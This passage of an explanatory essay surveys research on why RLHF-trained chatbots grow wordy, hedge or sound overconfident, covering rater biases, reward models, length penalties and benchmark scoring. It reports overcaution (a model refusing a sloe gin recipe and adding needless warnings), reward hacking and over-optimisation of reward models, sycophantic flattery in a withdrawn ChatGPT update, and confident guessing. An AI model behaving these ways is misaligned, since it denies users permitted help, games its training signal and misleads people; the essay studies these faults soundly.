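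After this training, the share of requests to which the models responded with a question rose from 12% to 56% for Llama 2, from 40% to 57% for Llama 3 and from 43% to 61% for Gemma. Their answers also matched the users' intended ones somewhat better. So a reward that takes the next exchange into account can teach a model to ask. However, the researchers did not train comparable models to choose between asking and answering using single-message ratings, so the result doesn't establish that such ratings discourage questions. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence that they do. It reports that training on the preference data of the time made models less likely to check for mutual understanding, such as by asking what someone meant. But this could have happened because the raters preferred direct answers.

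For length itself, the most relevant experiment is by Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*. They share Schulman's diagnosis and had a small Llama model practise on simulated users. For each possible reply, a program played out the next few turns and scored the resulting conversation as

reward = task success + engagement − length penalty,

where the penalty grows with the amount of text, up to a cap. In conversations about mathematics problems, the average amount of text the model wrote fell by 30%, from about 3,400 tokens to 2,370, while its accuracy rose from 11% to 16.5%. In a separate trial, 201 people wrote documents with an AI assistant. Those using the retrained model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time.

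A model that loses points for length will write less, so the 30% is a poor measure of what looking ahead contributes. Wu and colleagues therefore also trained a version with the same reward components but no simulated future turns. On a document-editing task, the versions that looked ahead did better on both length and quality. This is decent evidence that single-message rewards encourage extra text. But human raters played no part in this training, so we can't tell from it which answers OpenAI's trainers would have preferred if they had seen whole conversations.

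Wu and colleagues also tried simply telling the original model to ask questions. This helped a little, but the model sometimes asked unnecessary ones. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a test of when newer models ask for clarification, likewise reports that prompting alone can shift the balance between keeping conversations short and understanding requests correctly. Llama 4 Scout often reached the right answer but lost points for long exchanges. A developer can evidently change this behaviour without altering the rater instructions.

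### Verbosity at other companies

In *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that his company's models, and he thought others too, were also too verbose and repetitive for a period. He said developers can penalise a model for talking too long, but if they do it crudely, the model cuts the wrong things. For example, when asked for a program, it writes only part of the code and adds "Rest of the code goes here".

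Amodei described a remedy and its side effect but did not name a cause, and his remarks support none of the four links. The spread of verbosity across companies is more informative. If several companies with separate guidelines all produced wordy chatbots, a shared taste or a common way of rating is a more likely cause than the wording of one company's guidelines. But their guidelines may have been similar, or the models may have become wordy by training on each other's text.

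It may also matter who rates the answer. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes Schulman as calling it an important and understudied question whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the replies. Schulman was talking about sycophancy, but the question also applies to length. The person who asked about moss knows it is on the patio and finds five-sixths of the overview useless, while a stranger rating the same reply doesn't know where the moss is and may reasonably give the reply credit for covering everything. OpenAI's launch post doesn't make clear whether trainers ranked replies in their own conversations or in other people's.

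Having people rate the replies to their own prompts might therefore favor shorter answers, but Schulman thought it probably leads to sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's model with an added reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users, who know what they meant and have to wait for the text to appear. The updated model flattered people so much that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company thought the new reward had probably contributed, since users' feedback can favor agreeable answers.

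## Experiments on length in ratings, reward models and training

OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's long answers on its trainers' preferences and on over-optimisation, but it published no measurements of either. Other experiments have measured length bias at each step of training. They suggest that people only slightly prefer longer answers, and dislike them when the extra words add nothing, while many reward models weight length much more heavily than people do.

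### How much people like long answers

In 2020, OpenAI used comparisons from paid raters to train models that summarised Reddit posts. Its instructions to raters listed six qualities of a good summary, generally giving more weight to those near the top. Being "short and to-the-point" came fifth, after essence, clarity, accuracy and purpose. Despite this instruction, raters preferred longer summaries, so the trained models wrote longer ones than Reddit users had, within a limit of 24 to 48 tokens.

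To find out how much of the models' success came from length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted the rater's choice from the sources of the two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the expected result for summaries of equal length. The models' advantage over the Reddit users shrank but remained.

Length mattered even more for news articles. On average, raters gave the first three sentences of an article 6.23 out of 7 and the news site's own highlights 5.54, but the opening sentences were about 50% longer. A similar regression estimated that the opening sentences would score 5.68 if both texts were the same length, so about four-fifths of the gap was associated with length. The researchers then read a sample of the judgments. In 20 of 143 cases, raters had scored the opening sentences at least three points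 higher. The highlights omitted a key point in 13 of those 20 cases and included information that wasn't in the article in 10, so raters had good reasons to choose the longer text, at least in these cases.

In ordinary comparisons, people have a modest preference for longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* reports that raters chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, a public dataset of human judgments on long answers to open-ended questions. The figure doesn't show whether they liked the length or the additional content.

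Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to isolate the effect of length. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to be longer while changing nothing else, and rewrote that longer version to be shorter. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority preferred the longer version only 33.7% of the time. About 90 pairs had a clear majority, so the margin of error is roughly ten points either way, and the preference for the shorter version is unlikely to be chance.

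The general instructions printed in the study don't mention length, and participants disliked padding without being told to penalise it. The instructions do ask them to attend closely to "the content and formatting" and to justify each choice in detail, which may have made them read more carefully than a rater with a long queue of comparisons. The rewriting also didn't isolate length perfectly. In a sample pair about the benefits of exercise, the longer answer adds cortisol and "muscular fortification", so some participants may have been rejecting jargon rather than length.

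This result is compatible with the WebGPT one, because a rater could prefer fuller answers and still dislike padding. In ordinary pairs, the longer answer often contains something useful that the shorter one lacks, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to hold the content fixed.

### AI models as raters

Developers can also have a language model compare answers. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) put the cost at about five cents per judgment, a fifteenth of an earlier estimate for human raters. They had a small model write 100 answers to each of three creative-writing prompts, then asked GPT-4 to choose between pairs. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted inconsistent verdicts as draws. When one answer was much longer than the other, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer one.

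The longer answers might have been better, so the researchers also compared GPT-4's choices with people's on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices between conversations. People tended to favor longer responses there too. GPT-4 usually agreed with them when they had chosen the longer response, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. The researchers scored this gap, with zero meaning that length has no effect on agreement. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

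Newer models had a similar fault. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave their pairs to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked which response was better, with no guidance on length. Of the five traits they tested (length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), the models' judgments differed most from people's on length and vagueness. If a developer uses such a model in place of human raters, the chatbot may become wordier than it would have with human raters.

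### What reward models learn from the ratings

*A Long Way to Go* examined length at each stage from the comparisons to the trained model. The researchers trained reward models on three datasets, WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, and used each reward model to train a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. People labeled the WebGPT comparisons. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, with answers ranked by users' upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a model wrote both answers, one of them under a prompt designed to make it worse.

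| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over starting model, normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
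| Win rate over starting model, length as reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The first two rows show the bias growing between the ratings and the reward model. WebGPT's raters had the weakest preference for longer answers, yet the reward model trained on their choices had the strongest correlation with length. (The researchers measured the correlation among eight answers to the same prompt, so it does not merely reflect that some questions need longer answers.)

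Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the raters' choice in 55.7% of WebGPT's comparisons, and the reward model matched it in 61.5%. When the researchers discarded comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often, the model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, little better than chance. The smaller dataset may explain some of the drop, but the model had apparently learned little from these raters that was independent of length.

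The researchers looked for the reason by tracking the reward models' confidence in each comparison during training. On most comparisons, the two answers' scores stayed close. Where the scores clearly differed, the longer answer nearly always scored higher, even when raters had chosen the shorter one. A plausible explanation is that raters' other reasons, such as a correct date or a clearer explanation, vary from one question to the next, while length is easy to detect in every pair. A small preference for length can then become the main thing a reward model learns, even if raters chose mostly for other reasons.

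Balancing the data did not always cure this. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length only fell from 0.67 to 0.62.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found a sharper disagreement between people and four reward models trained on Skywork, a public collection that combines several preference datasets. The reward models favored the longer rewrite 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. In 2,500 comparisons from the training data, length was about as closely related to human choices as it was in the researchers' own pairs, where people had mostly rejected the longer version. The raters' preferences are therefore unlikely to fully explain what the reward models learned.

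When only one of two answers in the training data contained a list, raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time. The reward models also scored answers with lists higher, and they matched people's preferences more closely on this trait than on any other. Training therefore reproduced the preference for lists fairly well, although the same process got another preference wrong.

People mostly chose the unpadded versions, so if one of these reward models led a chatbot to pad its answers, the chatbot would be over-optimising the reward model rather than amplifying a human preference.

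Newer reward models can have the opposite bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on school mathematics problems, because a solution can be made much longer and remain correct. For each problem, they generated a wrong solution (184 words on average), a correct one of similar length (171 words) and a verbose version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without length bias should choose the correct solution over the wrong one equally often whether the correct one is short or verbose.

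None of the five did. An older reward model, released in 2023, performed at chance when the solutions were similar in length, but often chose the correct one when it was verbose. Several newer models made the opposite error and were more likely to choose a wrong answer when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues found that such efforts can overcorrect. A chatbot trained with one of these reward models might still be wordy, but the reward model would probably not be the cause.

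### Length as the only reward

Training lengthened the answers in all three settings in the table. *A Long Way to Go* estimates how much of the gain in reward came from this by sorting answers into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing the average reward in each bin before and after training. Improvement within a bin cannot come from much longer text. On WebGPT, improvement within bins accounted for 2% of the total gain, so the model had learned to score better almost entirely by writing more.

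They then dispensed with the reward model and trained on length alone, using

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|,

with targets of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer earned the full reward at the target length, whatever it contained. The resulting models beat the starting model about as often as those trained on human or synthetic preferences did.

AI judges stood in for people in deciding these win rates, and they may have had a length bias too. But length alone cannot explain the results. When the researchers had the WebGPT starting model write eight answers and kept the longest, the kept answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. The model trained on length wrote shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens, but won 56%. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetitive filler, leaving more descriptive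 writing as the best way to earn the reward.

Tripling that penalty cut the average length on WebGPT from 230 to 120 tokens, and these answers lost to those from normal training slightly more often than they beat them. Length still accounted for 85% of the gain in reward, so the larger penalty did not make other features matter much more.

Changing the comparisons had a larger effect on the Stack data. After the researchers balanced that data for length, training shortened the model's answers from 203 tokens to 148. The judges preferred these answers to those from normal training 57% of the time. Balancing gave worse results on RLCD, and on WebGPT the reward model was too inaccurate to be of much use. Still, the Stack result shows that changing the preference data can make training shorten answers instead of lengthening them.

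Rubric-based training, a newer method in which an answer earns points for meeting items on a written list, can also encourage length. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over one training run. Longer answers met more of the items that reward including something, but length had essentially no relation to items that reward leaving something out. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

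These are correlations, and the researchers do not claim that the rubrics caused the growth. But a rubric could favor longer answers without asking for them. If a rubric for the question about moss gives a point each for lawns, patios, roofs and walls, the overview wins even though no item mentions length. An instruction to human raters to reward completeness could work in the same way, so a guideline could encourage longer answers even if it never uses the word "length".

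### Correcting the bias

The 2020 method of predicting choices at equal length is now a common way to correct evaluations. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes how AlpacaEval 2, a popular chatbot test, fits a regression to its judge's preferences and then removes the length term. This makes comparisons between chatbots fairer without changing the chatbots themselves. The researchers also warn that models might still game the corrected score.

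Other corrections act on the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues added 1,000 training pairs that ranked a good answer above a worse one padded by GPT-4o. This lowered the reward models' preference for longer answers by 15.2 percentage points. The models' disagreement with people about individual pairs fell by only 3.4 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11. A reward model can apparently favor long answers less often without getting much better at recognizing when length is useful.

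A reward model can also be corrected without retraining. Fein and colleagues fed theirs pairs of verbose and concise solutions and recorded the internal activations, the long lists of numbers from which the model calculates its score. Subtracting the average for concise solutions from the average for verbose ones gives a direction p that represents verbosity. They scaled p to length one and removed it from each new answer's activations h:

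corrected h = h − (p · h) p.

The gap between verbose and concise answers narrowed in both the older model that favored verbosity and the newer ones that penalized it, with no significant loss of accuracy on a general test. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats length as one of several related biases, along with the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text.

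The crudest remedy is to subtract points for every token while training the chatbot. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, did so with a small Llama model, using

reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100.

They trained four models at each of λ = 0, 4 and 8. As the penalty rose, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. With no penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the changes.

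Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When training penalizes length, it pushes the model toward other ways of raising its score, such as sounding certain. The researchers also point out that a length penalty discourages hedging. This is a problem for a developer who wants to reduce both verbosity and over-hedging, because the penalty applies to a doctor's honest doubt as well as to useless hedges.

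Length is also correlated with sycophancy. The researchers examined 14,375 responses from eight chatbots to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, after allowing for differences between chatbots and prompts. Rewarding brevity might therefore encourage sycophancy too, although the length penalty did not significantly change it in their training runs.

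Such side effects are easy to miss. The researchers retested a published correction that estimates how reward varies with length across many answers and adjusts the scores accordingly. It cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Training, however, depends on the correlation among answers to the same prompt, because those are the answers it compares. After the correction, the four strongest reward models favored shorter answers to the same prompt on one test and longer ones on another.

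Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The result depends on which chatbot the developer applies the corrected reward to. Suppose a length penalty raises the share of short answers from 50% to 75%. If a chatbot is overconfident in 35% of its answers regardless of length, that rate stays the same. But if another chatbot is overconfident in 60% of its short answers and 10% of its long ones, its overall rate rises from 35% to 47.5%. Both chatbots started at the same rate and used the same reward, so a tester has to look at what each writes after training. None of the 30 published studies of corrections they surveyed reported all the measurements needed to rule out that a correction had replaced one fault with another in this way.

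### Telling raters how to treat length

A developer could instead try to correct the ratings while collecting them. The simplest way is to tell raters to mark down needless text, as OpenAI did in its published InstructGPT guidance. For NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, raters instead scored verbosity separately. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 American contractors rated answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The guidelines defined every level of each scale and included worked examples. The dataset has 37,120 samples.

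With separate scores, raters can report that an answer is wordy without deciding how much that should count against it. The developer decides that later, for example by giving verbosity a negative weight in the reward. Coyne more generally recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions, because a developer may want raters to apply company policy on one question and to speak for the public on another. Length can still affect the other ratings, though, because a rater who takes a long answer for a thorough one may give it extra points for helpfulness.

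*HelpSteer2* (2024) offers some evidence that clearer guidance affects how people rate. It measures agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. During the project, the researchers and their supplier made several improvements, including clarifying how the guidelines applied to difficult cases. Over that time, kappa rose from 0.342 to 0.536 for verbosity and from 0.465 to 0.706 for helpfulness.

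Clarification probably contributed to this, but the project did not test it separately from the other improvements. Higher agreement also doesn't show which way the ratings moved, since raters who had disagreed about long answers might have converged on liking them.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) asked raters to compare answers and explain their choices, with guidance to focus on substance. Only 5.9% of the explanations mentioned stylistic factors such as politeness, which the researchers took as a sign that the guidance had worked. It may have, but raters who know they should judge substance will naturally write about substance, whatever swayed them. The researchers also classified verbosity separately from style, so the 5.9% does not cover it. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), 46.5% of the same dataset's explanations contained a word related to length, such as "concise", "detailed"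 or "thorough".

In the later dataset, raters used such words in 38.0% of explanations about code and 31.3% of those about general tasks. The researchers think the coding guidelines likely caused the difference by drawing attention to whether programs had enough explanatory comments. If so, raters pay attention to the kinds of length that their guidelines mention. But code differs from ordinary prose in many other ways, and the count combines praise for detailed answers with praise for concise ones.

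For length, the second of the four links has suggestive support. The third is partly established. Reward models clearly learn from raters' choices to score longer answers higher, sometimes with a stronger bias toward length than the raters had, but these studies do not trace that preference back to an instruction. The training experiments relevant to the fourth link varied the comparisons, the reward and the penalty, but not the rater instructions.

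The balanced Stack data suggest how large an effect an instruction might need to have. Balancing reduced the longer answer's share of wins from 59.6% to 50%, and the trained model went from lengthening its answers to shortening them. A guideline that lowered that share by ten percentage points might have a similar effect. It might also do less, because the researchers balanced the data by discarding comparisons, whereas a guideline would change raters' verdicts, probably most often on pairs where they were undecided.

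## Ratings that penalise expressions of uncertainty

In the ratings that researchers outside OpenAI have examined, people were slightly less likely to choose an answer that expressed doubt than a plain one, and reward models gave answers expressing doubt much lower scores. These results seem to contradict OpenAI's researchers, who had suspected that InstructGPT hedged too much partly because raters, told to reward humility, favored answers that hedge. Raters do tend to choose longer answers, as OpenAI said when it launched ChatGPT.

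### Doubt about facts

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied phrases that signal how sure a speaker is, which they divide into strengtheners ("I'm 100% certain") and weakeners ("I'm not sure, maybe"). Between June and November 2023, they put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Without special prompting, the models used either sort of phrase in at most 5% of answers. The researchers then tried 48 other prompts, most of which asked the model to express its certainty. On average, 20% of these answers contained a strengthener and 14% a weakener. Only 53% of the answers with strengtheners were correct.

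Developers have long since replaced all nine models, so these rates are historical. The researchers' search for a cause is still useful because they compared models at several stages of training. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, they compared a model with pretraining only (davinci), one with further training on sample answers (text-davinci-002) and one with RLHF (text-davinci-003). They also compared Meta's Llama 2 models before and after chat training. The models without RLHF used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the RLHF models did the reverse.

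This fits poorly with OpenAI's explanation, since text-davinci-003 was OpenAI's own model. But text-davinci-002 had reportedly also learned from human feedback, by another method, so the difference between the two models may come from the method rather than the raters.

Zhou and colleagues next tested a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. They gave it questions about capital cities, with replies built on 30 common phrases. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, replies expressing certainty scored 0.82, and replies expressing uncertainty scored −1.86.

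Finally, they searched four datasets used to train this reward model. Two came from OpenAI (WebGPT and the Reddit summaries), one came from Anthropic, and one was labelled synthetic in its title. Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters therefore had a small bias against expressions of uncertainty, but no particular preference for expressions of certainty.

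The bias against weakeners was small among raters but large in the reward model. Raters had chosen about 47% of the texts with a weakener. If the reward model's scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and weakened replies corresponds to odds of about 360 to 1 in favour of the plain reply. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the dataset texts differ in many ways besides the weakener, and a question about a capital city seldom calls for doubt. Even so, the pattern resembles the one for length, where reward models had a much stronger bias than the people whose choices they learned from.

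The scores may also explain why RLHF models used more strengtheners even though raters didn't favor them. When a prompt requires the model to express how certain it is, the model can't give a plain statement, and a strengthener lowers the score less than an expression of uncertainty does.

Raters may penalise expressions of doubt partly because they never learn from the rating job how useful those expressions are. Zhou and colleagues also ran a trivia game in which people could rely on an AI agent's answer or look it up later. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored nothing. In one version, 25 people played 50 rounds in which expressions of certainty always came with correct answers and expressions of uncertainty with wrong ones. They learned the pattern within about 20 rounds and made the right decision 97% of the time overall.

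For these players, "I'm not sure" was valuable information. A rater who judges a single answer and then moves on has no chance to learn this, and may see an unsure answer only as one that somebody still has to check. This is an inference from the game, since its players did not rate anything. If it is right, the design of the rating task could bias raters against expressions of uncertainty under almost any instructions.

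### Reward models and stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a cruder signal of confidence, a score from 0 to 10 at the end of the answer. They first asked four small open models to answer multiple-choice questions and give this score. The two models with preference training mostly chose scores near the top, while the two without it used a wide range.

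To test whether reward models might be responsible, the researchers took pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and appended random confidence scores. High scores ranged from 7 to 10 and low ones from 0 to 3. The table shows the share of comparisons in which the answer named first won. ArmoRM is a reward model. Tulu 2 DPO is a chatbot trained directly on comparisons, which can also serve as a reward model.

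| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer against worse answer, no scores | 92% | 75% |
| Better answer: high score against low score | 97% | 60% |
| Worse answer: high score against low score | 87% | 59% |
| Better answer with low score against worse answer with high score | 41% | 64% |

In the second and third rows, the two answers are identical except for the number. ArmoRM nearly always scored the confident copy higher, even when the answer was bad. In the last row, the numbers led ArmoRM to score the worse answer higher most of the time. The bias was much weaker in Tulu 2 DPO, so its strength depends on the model.

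How this bias relates to raters is less clear. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally lack answers with explicit confidence scores, so raters are very unlikely to have taught the models to favour a confidence score of 9 over a 2. The models must have generalised from something else, perhaps ordinary expressions of doubt. Because the researchers added numbers rather than phrases such as "possibly", the result may not apply to hedges in prose.

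They also showed that a developer can reduce the bias without new ratings. One of their two methods changes the reward during training to

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (confidence − 0.5),

where r is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, the average is a running one over recent answers, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. Suppose an answer scores one point above average. Stating a confidence of 0.9 then adds 0.8 to its reward. If the answer scores one point below average, the same confidence costs it 0.8, and a stated confidence of 0.1 gains 0.8. Doubt pays when the answer is poor.

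The other method retrains the reward model to reward high confidence in the answers raters chose and low confidence in those they rejected. With Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems, this cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points compared with ordinary RLHF. Both methods depend on the reward model or the original ratings to identify good answers, so neither would help much if raters could not recognise a wrong answer.

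### Confident wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers check answers for specific errors while another rated their overall quality from 1 to 5. The second group was told to use "whatever criteria you think are important", so its scores give a fair picture of how raters judge answers without set criteria. In a first experiment with 900 outputs, refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score more than any other error, and much more than factual errors did.

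In a second experiment, the researchers varied how assertive the answers were by telling each model to respond either "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or authoritatively and persuasively. They didn't tell the raters about these instructions. The researchers also checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table shows how often the raters and the researchers found a factual error, excluding refusals.

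| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found an error in | Researchers found an error in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers thought the assertive answers were the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, but the researchers found the reverse. Although the crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, they missed errors in every style, and far more in the assertive answers. The researchers acknowledge that their own figures, which come from a smaller sample, are not strictly unbiased. They suggest that the cautious answers were more accurate because they tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

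Cautious answers received the lowest quality ratings, and across all answers the correlation between perceived assertiveness and quality was 0.68. Some of this pattern must reflect real differences in usefulness, because asking for caution raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The direction of causation is also unclear, since people may perceive a good answer as more assertive.

Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness. Raters found Llama 2 13B, which had RLHF, more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of quality. But the models came from different companies and had different training data, so RLHF is only one possible reason. Both models date from 2023, so the finding about the raters is likely to hold for longer than the finding about the models.

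### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Developers also compete on standard tests called benchmarks and use the results to guide their models' development. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that these tests encourage models to guess confidently when they are unsure. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, where an earlier team had worried about rewarding humility too much.

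Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.05, while "I don't know" scores zero. Under this rule, guessing never lowers a model's expected score. One study of ten widely used benchmarks found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a scale from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

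Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that has a probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points if it answers. This is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper gives it as 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.2 points and should answer, while one that is 70% sure can expect to lose 0.2 and should say it doesn't know.

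This is another reason for unwarranted confidence. It does not involve raters, and would apply even if every rater valued honest doubt. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, a 2026 paper on measuring how reliable people find chatbots, treats test scoring and human feedback as complementary explanations of false statements, alongside mathematical limits on what any model can get right. It also cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. If so, models sometimes fail to express doubt because of what training rewards, not because they lack signals of their uncertainty.

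The pressure from benchmarks also applies mainly to questions with a definite right answer, because nearly all benchmark questions are of that kind. A developer who trains a model to do well on them encourages firm answers about dates and chemical formulas, but not about whether a novel is any good.

### Three kinds of hedging

People use "hedging" to mean at least three habits, and a chatbot can do too much of one and too little of another.

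Zhou and colleagues measured expressions of doubt about facts. Kalai and colleagues give an example of a model failing to express such doubt. In May 2025 they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Either "I don't know" or "sometime in autumn" would have been correct.

Evasion is refusing to pick one answer. A chatbot asked whether a hot dog is a sandwich might say that it depends on individual beliefs. The chatbot isn't missing any fact it could look up. It could say that meat in a split roll is a sandwich, and anyone who disagreed would know what they were disagreeing with.

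Hosking and colleagues asked Llama 2 13B how to make sloe gin, a liqueur of gin, sloes and sugar. Instead of giving a recipe, it warned that making the liqueur might be illegal in some places and that some recipes contained toxic ingredients, then suggested buying an alternative. When told to be authoritative, it began a recipe but still advised the user to consult a medical professional before drinking alcohol. Raters found this same model unusually assertive for its quality, so an assertive manner evidently does not rule out frequent warnings.

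Evasive answers can sound confident. InstructGPT's answer about the pumpkin was a flat statement that nobody could predict the result, and "There is no clear answer to this question" contains no "maybe" or "I think". A reward model that penalises doubtful phrases might not penalise such sentences. The same training could therefore produce a chatbot that invents a birthday without hesitation but refuses to say what a cannonball does to a pumpkin.

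Ratings support the distinction. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for traits that predict raters' choices, without choosing the traits in advance. They converted the difference between the two answers in each pair into a list of numbers, and trained a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break it down into a few recurring features. They had a language model describe each feature in words, then estimated how much having the feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant. They did this for seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows the features most relevant to hedging.

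| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone without partisan language | +9 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
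| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |

PRISM's participants talked with chatbots about contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. They disliked answers that declined to take any position and answers that took a firm one. They preferred answers that engaged with the question and presented several views neutrally. Many people would consider this polite on a subject like abortion, but in response to an uncontroversial question it looks much like the over-hedging that OpenAI described.

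Reddit users, by contrast, favored the unqualified answer, and the effect in Community Alignment is too small to be sure it is real. The HH-RLHF feature combines doubt and deflection, so we can't tell which one raters were punishing. These are also correlations, as Movva and colleagues stress, so raters may have been responding to something else that tends to accompany the feature. Still, the results make it hard to argue that raters in general like or dislike hedging, since their preference depends on what the answer hedges about and who is judging.

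### Do these ratings refute OpenAI?

OpenAI's suspicion was about what its raters did under a particular instruction, so testing it would require ratings made under that instruction. None of the datasets described here contains InstructGPT's comparisons, and the two OpenAI datasets that Zhou and colleagues searched came from separate projects. A finding that other people, with other guidance, chose answers expressing uncertainty slightly less often does not rule out that OpenAI's raters chose them slightly more often.

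The bias against hedging is small enough that rater instructions could quite plausibly explain it. In the idealised calculation for InstructGPT, training raised the share of hedged answers from 20% to 65% when raters preferred them 51% of the time. With the 47% preference found in Zhou and colleagues' datasets, the same calculation gives a share below 0.1%. An instruction that shifted raters' preferences by only four percentage points could therefore determine whether training increases or reduces hedging, although the real difference would be much smaller than the calculated one.

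Hosking and colleagues provide some evidence that the rating task can influence raters in this way. Their first group of crowdworkers looked for errors and gave each answer an overall quality score. These scores were more closely related to almost every type of error than the scores from people who had not seen the list of error types. Asking raters to look for something seems to make them give it more weight, even when they judge overall quality. A humility instruction might have had a similar effect, although nobody has tested one.

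The choice of answers matters as much as the instructions. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment got the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values, but rated answers that were produced differently. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and often differed in whether the model engaged with the question at all. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers meant to express diverse values, so they differed mainly in content. Community Alignment raters therefore had fewer chances to reward or punish a refusal to engage. Even ratings made under OpenAI's exact instruction would need to include the right pairs of answers, such as a pumpkin answer with hedges and an equally good one without.

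The datasets show that raters do not necessarily reward hedging when left to their own judgment. This weakens one alternative to OpenAI's explanation, that InstructGPT's raters simply liked doubtful wording. If ratings did cause that wording, something probably had to overcome a mild dislike of it, and an instruction to reward humility is an obvious candidate. The argument is weaker for evasion, because PRISM's participants favored neutrality without being told to.

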